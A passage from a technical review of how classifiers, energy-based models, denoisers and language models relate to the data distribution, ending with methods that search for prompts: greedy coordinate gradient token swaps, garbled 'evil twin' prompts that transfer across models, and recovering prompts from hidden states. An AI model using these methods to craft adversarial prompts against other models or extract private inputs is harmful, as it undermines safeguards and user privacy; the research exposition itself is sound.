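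Smith and colleagues then fitted a formula that predicts the share of matched faces from a classifier's accuracy with and without adversarial attacks. They fitted it to four kinds of classifier and tested it on others. With stronger inversion attacks and the robust evaluator, its predictions for the other classifiers had a pseudo-R² of 0.740, where 1 would be perfect. This suggests that more robust classifiers are generally easier to invert.

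Other researchers use robust networks to guide image generators. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports that a diffusion model produces better images when a robust classifier guides it. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026), Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues use a robust network's features to measure how different two images look. This helps them find realistic changes to an image that alter another classifier's answer.

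### Sample frequencies and accuracy

Adversarial training adds no term for p(x). In the example with two Gaussians, suppose an attacker can move each input x by up to 0.5. The worst attack moves every input towards the other class, so the class centres shift from ±2 to ±1.5. The best robust classifier then has a logit difference of 3x instead of 4x. This difference still grows without limit, so a search for inputs that favour the right-hand class can still move arbitrarily far from the data. The example has only one dimension, so there are no off-manifold directions along which robust training could flatten the logits.

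In images, the search also goes far beyond the changes used in training. Santurkar and colleagues let it move a distance of up to 40 from the seed, while the attack in training moved at most 3. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) notes that the training objective doesn't directly guide class boundaries outside these small neighbourhoods. Salvatore and colleagues found that more robust networks have accepted sets of lower dimension, but this doesn't make the images in those sets occur with the right frequencies.

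Sample variety depends heavily on the seeds. Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models* that robust classifiers trade image quality against variety, and improved both by drawing better seeds from the training images of each class and using the energy to decide when to stop sampling. These seeds add information about the data that the classifier doesn't supply.

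One can instead add a term for p(x) to the training objective. When Zhu and colleagues did this and based the attack on the labelled energy, the Inception Score on CIFAR-10 rose from 7.50 to 8.80. *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a robust classifier with a generative term and gets competitive images at 256 × 256 pixels. The network learns from this generative term which images can occur, but not how often they do.

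Robust training also tends to lower accuracy. The ImageNet classifier that Santurkar and colleagues used to generate images was only 45% accurate. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can improve accuracy when there are few training images, especially on MNIST, but lowers it when there are many. Accuracy falls less when ε, the limit on the attack, is smaller. *MAGIC* (2022) uses a "quasi-robust" classifier trained with a small ε, which stays accurate and still has structured gradients.

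## Which training objectives make a network recover the data distribution?

At least three training objectives have the data distribution as their ideal solution. A network can learn to tell data from a known kind of noise, to give real images lower energy than its own samples, or to remove noise from images. Denoising has worked best on photographs. Telling data from noise is too easy in high dimensions to teach a network much, and energy models can generate good images even when their energy describes a very different distribution. But a denoiser that fitted its training set perfectly could only reproduce the images in that set.

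### Telling data from noise

Ordinary label sets have no class for inputs that aren't real data. Suppose a network learns only that distinction. Half of its training inputs are real images, drawn from p(x), and half come from a noise distribution q(x) with a known formula. The network has a single logit f(x), and its probability that x is real is 1/(1 + e^{−f(x)}). By Bayes' rule, the true probability is

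$$\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)} = \frac{1}{1 + q(x)/p(x)}$$

Cross-entropy is lowest when the two agree at every input, so the ideal logit is

$$f^*(x) = \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Noise-contrastive estimation, which Gutmann and Hyvärinen introduced in 2010, trains a classifier to distinguish data from samples of a known noise distribution q(x). If the two are equally common in training, the optimal classifier's log-odds f(x) equal log(p(x)/q(x)), where p(x) is the data distribution. Multiplying q(x) by e^{f(x)} therefore gives p(x), including its normalising constant. Any change to f changes a prediction, so the objective can determine p(x), which the softmax of an ordinary classifier leaves undetermined. Grathwohl and colleagues note that such methods are hard to extend to high-dimensional data.

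For example, if the data are 784 independent pixels from N(0, 1) and the noise comes from N(0, 4), which has twice the standard deviation, the ideal logit is 784 ln 2 − ⅜‖x‖². That is about +249 for typical data and −633 for typical noise. A network that overestimates the data's standard deviation by 10% implies the density N(0, 1.21) and gives typical data a logit of about +243. The loss on such an input is about e^{−249} for the ideal network and e^{−243} for the mistaken one, a difference too small to affect training. Yet the two implied densities barely overlap, since almost all draws from the correct density have a length close to 28 and almost all from the mistaken one have a length close to 31.

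The same objective works well when the data is a single pixel. Data and noise overlap so much that even the best classifier is often unsure, so a wrong estimate of p(x) raises the loss noticeably. Noise that looked more like photographs would help in high dimensions too, but a formula for such noise would require a good model of photographs in the first place.

### Lowering the energy of data and raising it elsewhere

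An energy-based model, with p_θ(x) = exp(−E_θ(x))/Z, can supply its own comparison images. Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the weights θ to make the training images as probable as possible. The average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[-\log p_\theta(x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[E_\theta(x)\big] + \log Z$$

Z itself remains unknown, but the gradient of log Z is an average over the model's own samples:

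$$\frac{\partial \log Z}{\partial \theta} = \frac{1}{Z}\int \frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\, e^{-E_\theta(x)}\,dx = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\left[\frac{\partial E_\theta(x)}{\partial \theta}\right]$$

The gradient of the loss is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\frac{\partial E_\theta(x)}{\partial \theta}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\left[\frac{\partial E_\theta(x)}{\partial \theta}\right]$$

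Each training step lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images that the model generates. These two effects cancel when the real and generated images have the same distribution. For example, if E = θx²/2, the model is a Gaussian with variance 1/θ. The gradient is half the difference between the data's variance and 1/θ, so it is zero only when the model's variance equals the data's.

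Every training step needs fresh samples from the current model, and a Langevin chain that starts from random pixels takes a long time to produce them. In *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*, Du and Mordatch (2019) kept a buffer of earlier samples, continued 95% of their chains from it and started the other 5% from random pixels. To keep training stable, they also limited how steeply the energy could change and penalised large energies.

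On CIFAR-10, Du and Mordatch's samples had an FID (lower is better) of 40.58 without class labels and 37.9 with them. A generative adversarial network of the time scored 21.7 and 25.5. The energies of training and test images had almost identical histograms, which suggests that the model had not memorised its training set. But running the sampler for many steps made the colours too saturated.

Another method, contrastive divergence, starts each chain from a training image. *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (2026) points out that the model then learns from small changes to real images and is not directly trained to create images from scratch.

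### Short and long chains

The oversaturated images appeared because the energy models assigned most of their probability to images that look nothing like the data. Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, trained convolutional energy models with chains of only 100 steps, each starting from uniform noise. After training, 100 steps from new noise produced realistic and varied digits, flowers and faces. When they ran the chains much longer, the images lost their realism and reached far lower energies than real photographs. They found the same defect in the earlier energy models they examined.

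A one-dimensional example shows how training can end up there. Let the data follow N(0, 1), and use the energy θx²/2 again. Start every chain from Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10, and take ten steps of

$$x \leftarrow x - 0.01\,\theta x$$

without adding noise. Training stops changing θ once the results have the same variance as the data. To shrink the standard deviation from 10 to 1 in ten steps, each step must multiply x by 0.794, which gives θ ≈ 20.6. The samples now have exactly the right distribution. But the density that the energy defines has a standard deviation of 1/√20.6, or about 0.22, when it should be 1. If the chains ran for ten more steps, the standard deviation of the samples would fall to 0.1.

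So the distribution of the samples depends on the starting noise, the step size and the number of steps, as well as the energy. Nijkamp and colleagues saw this in their image models. The chains moved in nearly straight lines from the noise to an image, and training adjusted the steepness of the energy so that the chosen number of steps covered the distance. Using more steps in training didn't help, because the energy became less steep.

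They could avoid this by adding enough noise to the chains and choosing its size carefully. For 32 × 32 images with pixel values between −1 and 1, a noise level of about 0.015 worked. They also stored 10,000 images and ran 500 more steps on a batch of them before each update. Starting from fresh noise each time would have taken about 20,000 steps. With this training, images stayed realistic in long chains, which they believed no earlier energy model of this kind had achieved. In two-dimensional tests, where they knew the true density, the learned energy matched it closely. The energies trained with short chains were concentrated in much too small an area.

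Even these long chains are a weak test of whether the model gives each kind of image the right probability. *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model* (2019) explains that chains on image energies usually stay trapped near one kind of image. If a chain starts at a sunflower and keeps producing sunflowers, the energy is reasonable around sunflowers, but the chain doesn't show whether the model makes sunflowers twice as common as roses.

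### Joint energy models

Grathwohl and colleagues added the maximum-likelihood term to an ordinary classifier, using the reading of its logits as an energy. Their joint energy model minimises

$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \log p_\theta(x)$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy, and the second determines the part of the logits that cross-entropy leaves free. A Wide ResNet trained this way on CIFAR-10, with a buffer of 10,000 samples and 20 sampling steps per update, classified 92.9% of test images correctly, compared with 95.8% for the usual version of the network. Its samples had an FID of 38.4. About three quarters of the lost accuracy came from removing batch normalisation, before the energy term was added.

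When Grathwohl and colleagues started from noise and searched for an image that the network would confidently classify as a car, parts of cars appeared. The same search with the ordinary classifier had produced unstructured noise. The published scores for images of a chosen class somewhat overstate sample quality, because they cover only the 10% of samples that the classifier was most confident about. The sampler was also far from a true Langevin chain, which at that step size would add noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4. They used 0.01, which made the sampler close to plain gradient ascent.

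Their models regularly diverged during training, and they had to restart with a lower learning rate or stronger regularisation. Knopov (2026) repeated the experiment in *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models* and reached 92.88% accuracy and an FID of 44.46. All four training runs, two of them with a modified sampler, improved steadily and then collapsed between the 115th and 132nd pass through the data. In the two runs with complete logs, accuracy fell to between 12% and 24% within a single pass. The energy of real images hardly changed, but the energy of the model's own samples jumped. This fits the original paper's explanation that a single abnormal sample from the buffer can produce an enormous gradient, though Knopov didn't have the records to confirm it.

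Knopov also tested the energy directly, by comparing CIFAR-10 photographs with pictures of house numbers. A model of CIFAR-10 should assign lower density to the house numbers, and chance would give 50%. In one run, a random CIFAR-10 photograph had a higher density than a house-number picture only 42% to 57% of the time, depending on the stage of training. In another run, the share rose from about 34% to 61%. Grathwohl and colleagues had reported 67%. The samples were recognisable throughout most of training, so a model can produce passable images even when its energy barely separates its own training data from pictures of something else.

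Later joint energy-based models generate better images. *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models* (2022) smoothed the energy and reached 96.0% accuracy with an FID of 11.4. *Your Classifier Can Do More* adds an adversarial term that gives attacked images nearly the same energy as the originals. In one version, training only on the class probabilities of attacked images gave an FID of 173.5. Adding the adversarial energy term lowered it to 42.6, and adding the ordinary maximum-likelihood term as well lowered it to 39.7, so most of the improvement came from flattening the energy around real images. Researchers still use joint energy models for other purposes, such as the comparison with human vision in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026).

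d'Hondt, Kwolek and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data*, compared several kinds of joint model on 29 datasets of tables. Energy-based models classified well but generated less realistic records than the other kinds. One of the energy-based models needed no sampling during training, because it compared the energy of each record with the energies of slightly altered copies. Generating records from it still took a chain. Probabilistic circuits, which consist of sums and products arranged so that a computer can calculate the total probability exactly, need no chain at all. d'Hondt and colleagues found that they were among the best generators for large tables. Their restricted structure makes exact sampling possible, and an ordinary image classifier doesn't have it.

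### Replacing the chain with an adversarial search

Yin and colleagues removed the Langevin chain from joint training. Their method starts from photographs of unrelated things and follows the energy gradient downhill for a fixed number of steps. A classifier then learns to distinguish the resulting images from real ones, using σ(−E(x)) as the probability that x is real, where σ is the logistic function. They combine this with ordinary adversarial training on the class labels. The gradient of the new loss shrinks when an energy becomes extreme, and none of their runs diverged.

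This is like training a network to tell data from noise, except that the comparison images change with the network. If the network gave common images a higher probability of being real than rare ones, the search would move the comparison images towards the common ones, and the next updates would lower the network's output there. Under ideal conditions, this ends only when the output is exactly one half for every image that can occur in the data. The energy is then zero on all of those images, and the logit of each class is log p(y | x), which carries no information about p(x). Yin and colleagues describe this loss of information as a significant theoretical limitation. Yin and two other colleagues had already found in *Learning Energy-Based Models with Adversarial Training* that such a network learns only which images can occur.

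The variety in the samples must therefore come largely from where the searches start and when they stop. For CIFAR-10, the searches start from images in the 80 Million Tiny Images collection, which is where CIFAR-10's images came from. For ImageNet, they start from photographs of objects outside the ImageNet classes. These starting images already have natural colours, textures and layouts. Yin and colleagues also trained a version that starts from random noise, and its samples were reasonable but worse.

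On ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, their best network had an FID of 3.29 and an accuracy of 75.78%. Its FID was slightly better than a latent diffusion model's 3.60 but worse than the 1.73 of the best generator in their comparison. Longer searches improved the images but made the classifier less accurate. On CIFAR-10, going from 40 steps to 50 lowered the FID from 9.12 to 7.57 and the accuracy from 91.92% to 90.72%.

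The table compares these models on CIFAR-10. *EGC* (2023), in the last row, trains an energy by denoising.

| Model | Accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Grathwohl and colleagues | 92.9% | 38.4 |
| Replication by Knopov | 92.88% | 44.46 |
| *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models* | 96.0% | 11.4 |
| *Your Classifier Can Do More* | 90.39% | 27.42 |
| Yin and colleagues, 40 steps | 91.92% | 9.12 |
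| *EGC* | 95.9% | 3.30 |

Small differences in this table mean little, because papers report different FIDs for the same model. For the 2022 model, the original paper gives 11.4, Yin and colleagues list 9.41, and *Your Classifier Can Do More* lists 17.38.

### Learning to remove noise

A denoiser receives an image with added noise, y = x + σz, where z is standard Gaussian noise, and tries to return the clean image x. Many clean images could have produced the same y. The guess with the lowest mean squared error is their average, weighted by how likely each one is, which is the conditional mean E[x | y]. This average determines the score of the noisy data. The density of noisy images is

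$$p_\sigma(y) = \int p(x)\, g(y-x)\, dx$$

where g is the density of the noise. Since g is Gaussian, its gradient with respect to y is g(y−x)(x−y)/σ², so

$$\nabla \log p_\sigma(y) = \frac{\int p(x)\, g(y-x)\, \frac{x-y}{\sigma^2}\, dx}{p_\sigma(y)} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x \mid y]-y}{\sigma^2}$$

Rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}[x\mid y] = y + \sigma^2\, \nabla \log p_\sigma(y)$$

To check the formula, suppose the data follow N(0, 1) and σ = 1. The noisy values y then follow N(0, 2), whose score is −y/2, so the right side, y plus σ² times the score, is y − y/2 = y/2. The left side, the average data value given y, is also y/2, because the data and the noise have equal variance and each contributes half of y on average.

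Training a denoiser therefore needs no samples from the model, no estimate of Z and no opponent. It only needs clean images and random numbers. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, show how the denoiser's mean squared error (MSE) limits the error in the distribution:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_\theta) \le \int_0^\infty \big(\mathrm{MSE}(f_\theta,\sigma^2) - \mathrm{MSE}(f^*,\sigma^2)\big)\, \sigma^{-3}\, d\sigma$$

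The network is f_θ, the ideal denoiser is f*, and p_θ is the distribution that a diffusion model generates when it uses f_θ as its denoiser. If f_θ denoises as well as f* at every noise level, p_θ is the data distribution, but a cross-entropy objective does not guarantee that the network recovers that distribution.

The derivative of the ideal denoiser is also informative:

$$\nabla f^*(y) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}[x\mid y]}{\sigma^2}$$

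The covariance is zero in any direction where the possible clean images don't vary, so the denoiser removes any noise in that direction. This moves the image back towards the data manifold, which a classifier's gradient doesn't do.

Training at many noise levels also teaches the network how common each kind of image is. Suppose 80% of the data follow N(−10, 1) and 20% follow N(10, 1). With little noise, almost no input falls between the two groups, and near either group the ideal output hardly depends on the proportions. A Langevin chain at that noise level would stay in whichever group it started in. With σ = 10, inputs near zero are common, and the ideal output for y = 0 is about −5.9, whereas it would be 0 if the groups were equally common. The network therefore has to learn the proportions to denoise very noisy inputs well.

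A diffusion model starts sampling at a high noise level and lowers it gradually, so samples can fall into groups in the right proportions before their details form. Knopov's modified sampler for the joint energy model came from this framework but kept the noise level fixed. It gave no detectable advantage, and its FID was about five points worse when sampling started from noise.

*EGC* combines denoising with classification in a single network. It classified CIFAR-10 images more accurately than an ordinary classifier of comparable design, so learning about p(x) need not make a classifier less accurate. But it doesn't necessarily make a classifier robust, since in the comparison by Yin and colleagues, *EGC* classified 78.9% of ImageNet photographs correctly without an adversarial attack and only 13.56% under one.

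### The distribution or the training set?

The derivations so far assume unlimited data. A real training set has N images, and the objective treats them as the whole distribution. The ideal denoiser is then

$$f^*(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, x_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(-\|y-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2)}{\sum_j \exp(-\|y-x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2)}$$

The ideal denoiser for a finite training set returns a weighted average of the training images, with more weight on images closer to the noisy input y. As the noise decreases, practically all the weight goes to a single image. If two training images are 10 apart and σ = 1, a noisy copy of one typically gives the other a weight of about e^{−50}, even though this much noise would obscure a picture with pixel values between 0 and 1. A diffusion model with this denoiser would always end at a training image. The other two objectives have the same problem, because their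 ideal solutions for a finite training set also put all the probability on the training images.

So a diffusion model that generates new images hasn't reached the lowest possible training loss. Several groups reported in 2023 that diffusion models sometimes copy their training images. To study when this happens, Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained denoisers on between 1 and 100,000 faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The network trained on one image practically memorised it and denoised other faces badly. With 100,000 training images, the network denoised new faces as well as its training faces at every noise level.

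They then trained pairs of networks on separate sets of faces, after removing duplicates, and generated an image from each network using the same starting noise. With up to 100 training faces, each network produced near copies of its own training images. With 1,000, the samples resembled training faces but had distorted regions. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces that were in neither training set. Results were similar for pictures of bedrooms and for a second architecture.

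Copying can't explain this agreement, because the networks had no training images in common. Comparing training and test error would have been weaker evidence, since two networks can have the same average error and still generate different images. But the agreement shows only that the result no longer depends on which faces were in the training set. Two networks with the same architecture could make the same mistakes, and Kadkhodaie and colleagues caution that good-looking samples don't rule this out.

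*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) explains how a network's architecture can prevent it from copying training images. It identifies two restrictions: locality, which means each output pixel depends only on a limited area of the noisy image around it, and equivariance, which means the network applies the same rule at every position. The ideal denoiser for a finite training set violates both, since it compares the whole noisy image with whole training images.

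The best denoiser that obeys the restrictions compares each patch of the noisy image with patches from anywhere in the training images. Different parts of the image can then follow different training images, as long as neighbouring parts fit together. The result is a mosaic of training patches, and the number of possible mosaics grows exponentially with the number of parts.

Kamb and Ganguli calculated what such a denoiser would generate and compared it with the output of trained convolutional networks. They adjusted a single setting that varies with the noise level. The median r² between prediction and output, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.95 on CIFAR-10, 0.94 on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and 0.96 on CelebA. The theory covers networks made only of convolutions, without the attention layers that many image generators use.

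A mosaic is new, but it needn't follow the data distribution. A rule that only makes neighbouring patches fit together can't ensure that a shirt has two sleeves. Local denoising could also explain the identical faces. Two large sets of faces contain nearly the same patches, so two local denoisers trained on them would produce nearly the same images from the same noise, even if those images didn't follow the distribution of real faces.

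Measuring a denoiser's error requires images for which the ideal denoiser is known. Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested their networks on artificial images made of smooth regions with smooth borders, and the networks performed nearly as well as possible. They also tested images from simple low-dimensional manifolds, where an ideal denoiser removes nearly all the noise that points off the manifold. The networks removed most of this noise but kept some wave-like patterns along edges and in smooth areas. Denoisers trained on photographs preserve the same kind of pattern, but preserving it was unnecessary for these images.

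## Do language models show the same behaviour?

A search for a prompt that makes a language model produce a chosen output often ends in gibberish, much as a search for an image that makes a classifier produce a chosen label ends in noise. Ordinary text generation doesn't have this problem, because it draws from the distribution that the model was trained to fit. A language model can also score how probable a prompt is, so it can supply the prior over inputs that an image classifier lacks.

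### Drawing text and searching for a prompt

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Language models are trained with the same cross-entropy loss as image classifiers, with the next token as the label, but each token then becomes part of the input for later tokens. Summed over a text, the losses equal −log P of the entire text, so the ideal solution is the distribution of the training texts. Sampling from the model means drawing a token from its predicted probabilities, appending it and repeating. This requires no Langevin chain, and the model's probabilities have no unknown normalising constant Z.

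Prompt search uses the same network as a map from inputs to outputs. It fixes an answer a and looks for the prompt q with the highest log P(a | q), however common or rare q is. Unreadable prompts also vastly outnumber readable ones. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) reports an average cross-entropy of 3.7 per token for 12-token pieces of ordinary text. That is like choosing among about 40 equally likely tokens at each step, which gives roughly 10¹⁹ typical texts of this length, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁵⁶ sequences.

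### Using gradients on tokens

A pixel can change slightly, but a token can't. The model first turns each token v into a vector E_v, its embedding, and the loss L has a gradient with respect to that vector. If g_i is the gradient at position i, replacing token u with token v changes the loss by roughly

$$\Delta L \approx (E_v - E_u)\cdot g_i$$

A single backward pass therefore estimates the effect of every possible replacement at every position. The estimates are rough, because two embeddings can be far apart, so the most common method, greedy coordinate gradient, uses them only to make a shortlist:

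1. For each position, list the tokens that should lower the loss most, for example the best 256.
2. Draw a few hundred random changes from these lists, each replacing one token.
3. Run every changed prompt through the model and keep the one with the lowest loss.
4. Repeat.

Another method, PEZ, keeps a continuous vector for each position. At every step it finds the nearest token embeddings, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the continuous vectors. If a method projects the vectors to the nearest tokens only at the end, those tokens may no longer have the intended effect.

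A third approach takes Langevin steps on token embeddings instead of pixels, then projects the result onto tokens. Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov proposed this kind of gradient-based sampling in 2022. The chain passes through vectors that don't correspond to any token, where training hasn't directly constrained the model. The projection also changes the distribution that the chain samples from.

### Unreadable prompts that act like readable ones

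Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, took a readable prompt p*, had the chat model Vicuna-7B write 100 answers to it, and searched for another prompt p that made those answers as likely as possible. They measured the match with an estimate of the KL divergence, where d_i is the i-th answer:

$$\hat d_{KL} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\log P(d_i \mid p^*) - \log P(d_i \mid p)\big]$$

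For "Describe the star formation process", they found a garbled string ending in "cation of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4. When they showed GPT-4 the answers and asked it to guess the prompt, it suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3. In geometric mean, the original answers are about 80 times less likely under the garbled prompt than under the original prompt, and about 12 million times less likely under the sensible paraphrase. The measure compares whole answers word for word, so a paraphrase can score badly even if it leads to a good answer in different words.

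Across 100 prompts, 54% of the searches that started from arbitrary tokens matched the original better than GPT-4's guess did. When the searches started from GPT-4's guess, 92% improved on it.

The garbled prompts also worked on other models. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 of them to 14 models and had GPT-4 rate how well each response answered the original prompt. Vicuna-7B, the model used in the search, got the top rating on 71 prompts, Gemini Pro on 75, and Claude 3 Haiku on 36, the fewest of the 14. Some of this transfer may come from ordinary words, since these searches started from GPT-4's readable guesses and some of the published strings still contain phrases such as "aerate soil".

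In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) examined what each token in such a string does. They collected 208 ten-token prompts that made the open model Pythia-6.9B produce a given continuation exactly. They could shorten 73% of these prompts, by 2.6 tokens on average, without changing the continuation. They could almost never remove the last token, which usually formed a natural word pair with the start of the continuation.

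They then tried 10,000 common tokens in place of each remaining token. Half of the tokens had 15 or fewer substitutes that left the continuation unchanged, and these were often related in meaning, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". Other tokens were fillers that hundreds of unrelated tokens could replace.

Melamed and colleagues had found that garbled prompts depended more on their individual tokens than readable prompts did. But they replaced each token with a single placeholder for unknown tokens and measured the change in the whole distribution of answers. Rakotonirina and colleagues instead tried many replacements and checked only the most likely continuation, so they could count a token as filler even if it affected the probabilities of other continuations.

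### Can garbled text convey facts?

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested whether models can read information from garbled text. They shuffled the words of a readable passage, inserted exclamation marks, and then swapped tokens to make two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, as likely as possible to translate the string back into the original. They then asked models ordinary questions about the garbled passages. One set of passages described invented entities, so that models couldn't answer from memory, and the other came from 100 simple arithmetic problems. The table shows the share of correct answers.

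| Passages and models | Readable text | Shuffled words | Garbled text after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, the two models used in the search | 93% | 48% | 90% |
| Invented facts, five other models | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Arithmetic, the two models used in the search | 74% | 16% | 31% |
| Arithmetic, five other models | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The search made the shuffled passages much easier to use, even for models not used in it, including GPT-4o. So the added tokens help not only because of quirks in the two models. Much of the information still comes from the original words. The results were much worse when Duan and colleagues removed those words from the starting string and kept the search from using them.

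They also fine-tuned three models on 1,000 instructions, either readable or garbled, paired with the same readable answers. The models trained on garbled instructions won 47% to 52% of response comparisons against those trained on readable ones. This is weaker evidence that the models understood the garbled instructions, because models can learn a good deal from the answers alone. On a separate benchmark, Gemma-2-9B scored 60.5% after training on either version and 58.2% after training with the instructions left empty. The gap was larger for Llama-3-70B, which scored 74.8% with garbled instructions and 63.1% with empty ones.

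### Activating a neuron with and without a fluency penalty

Prompt search can also target a neuron inside the model. Thompson and colleagues searched for 12-token prompts t that maximise

$$f(t) - \lambda\, H(t)$$

where f is the neuron's activation in Pythia-12B and H is the prompt's average cross-entropy per token, which is low for fluent text. They couldn't tell in advance which λ would suit a neuron, so they kept eight prompts at once, each with its own λ between 0.1 and 10. In each round they generated single-token changes to all eight and kept the best prompt for each λ. Every 30 rounds they restarted from a single survivor, because the search often got stuck.

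The table shows two of the neurons. Perplexity is e^H, so ordinary text of this length has a perplexity of about 40, and text one standard deviation above the mean has a perplexity of about 121.

| Neuron | Highest activation with perplexity below 100 | Highest activation found | Perplexity at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, neuron 0 | 2.59 | 6.71 | 156,520 |
| Layer 12, neuron 2 | 4.95 | 6.78 | 14,559 |

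To see whether real text could do as well, they chose random directions in the model's internal activations and searched for prompts that aligned with them. Unrestricted search found prompts that aligned more closely than the best matches from 100 million tokens of real text. When they limited the search to prompts with a cross-entropy of at most 6, real text aligned slightly better, so most of the search's advantage came from unusual strings.

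Such strings can still be informative. One neuron in layer 10 responded to "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". The search also found the misspelling "exmaple" and odd combinations such as "ie example, if", which would be hard to find by scanning a dataset. But across 60 runs, the highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single run can miss most of what activates a neuron.

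Later work extends these methods. For example, *ADAPT* (2026) searches for prompts that activate features found by sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's activations into simpler parts. Low cross-entropy is an imperfect measure of fluency. *ContextBench* (2025) reports that it favours generic sentences and repeated words. This is an example of the difference between the most probable point of a distribution and a typical draw.

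### A prior from the same network

By Bayes' rule, the log probability of a prompt q given an answer a, log P(q | a), equals log P(a | q) + log P(q), plus a constant for a given a. Unlike an image classifier, a language model can compute both terms, because it is trained on the tokens of both the prompt and the answer. The probabilities of all prompts of a given length add up to one, so raising the total probability of gibberish lowers that of real text.

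Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, used this formula to find questions for 371 given answers. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, on real questions and answers, and then sampled questions with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. Each step proposes replacing, inserting or deleting tokens, which turns q into q′, and accepts the change with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{P(a,q')\,Q(q\mid q')}{P(a,q)\,Q(q'\mid q)}\right)$$

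where Q is the probability of proposing the change. The sampler works directly on tokens, so it needs neither gradients nor projection. For the answer "Roger Federer", it returned "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page". Overall, its questions were the most fluent of the methods tested and made the answers only slightly less likely than the real questions did.

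Even with the same prior in the objective, greedy token swaps produced gibberish, such as "pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel", when they started from random tokens. The sampler had started from a readable question generated by a second model, which Nando Tezoh and colleagues had trained to produce questions from answers. When they started the greedy search in the same way, its results were broadly comparable to the sampler's.

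An automatic judge preferred the sampler's question for 329 of the 371 answers, but in that test only the sampler started from readable text. Nando Tezoh and colleagues also kept only the final question from each chain and didn't test whether different questions appeared at the right frequencies.

The prior matters more when the output is short. Log P(a | q) can't rise above zero, so if a real question gives a short answer a probability of 10%, gibberish can score at most 2.3 higher on this term. But at the perplexities above, ten tokens of gibberish score about 80 lower on the prior.

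With 100 long answers, the result reverses, because the garbled star-formation prompt had a divergence 11.9 lower than the paraphrase's. Over 100 answers, that adds up to about 1,190, far more than a loss of 80. Under a correctly weighted prior, the garbled prompt would still score higher than the paraphrase, though the original prompt would score higher than both. Melamed and colleagues tried a fluency penalty, which produced fewer strange tokens, but the penalised search matched the original prompt better than the unpenalised search did in only 30% of cases.

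### Recovering a prompt from hidden states

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that two different prompts almost never give the same hidden state at the last token, even if they lead to nearly the same output. This hidden state is the list of numbers the model uses to predict the next token. The theorem covers standard transformers with smooth components, random initial weights and a finite number of gradient descent steps.

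The squared distance between the hidden states of two different prompts is a smooth, real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues ruled out the first case by constructing weights for which the distance isn't zero. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of being in that set, and the researchers showed that gradient descent doesn't move them into it. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so with probability one they all have different hidden states. The researchers also checked about five billion pairs of prompts and found no identical hidden states in any of the models they tested.

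They turned this into a recovery algorithm, SIPIT, which needs the model's weights and the hidden states at every position. The hidden state at position t depends only on the tokens up to t, so SIPIT can recover the prompt one token at a time, from left to right. At each position, it tries candidate tokens, in an order guided by gradients, until one produces the matching hidden state. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average, while PEZ, the projection method, recovered none. A tenth of these prompts were random tokens, so the text didn't have to be readable for SIPIT to recover it.

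Prompts can be recovered even when the search at each position uses continuous embeddings and tests actual tokens only at the end. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) optimised one embedding at a time and then tested the nearest tokens. They recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% with more steps and a longer candidate list. SIPIT was faster and made no errors in their comparison. Gradients work well here because each position has its own detailed target, which a wrong token clearly fails to reproduce.

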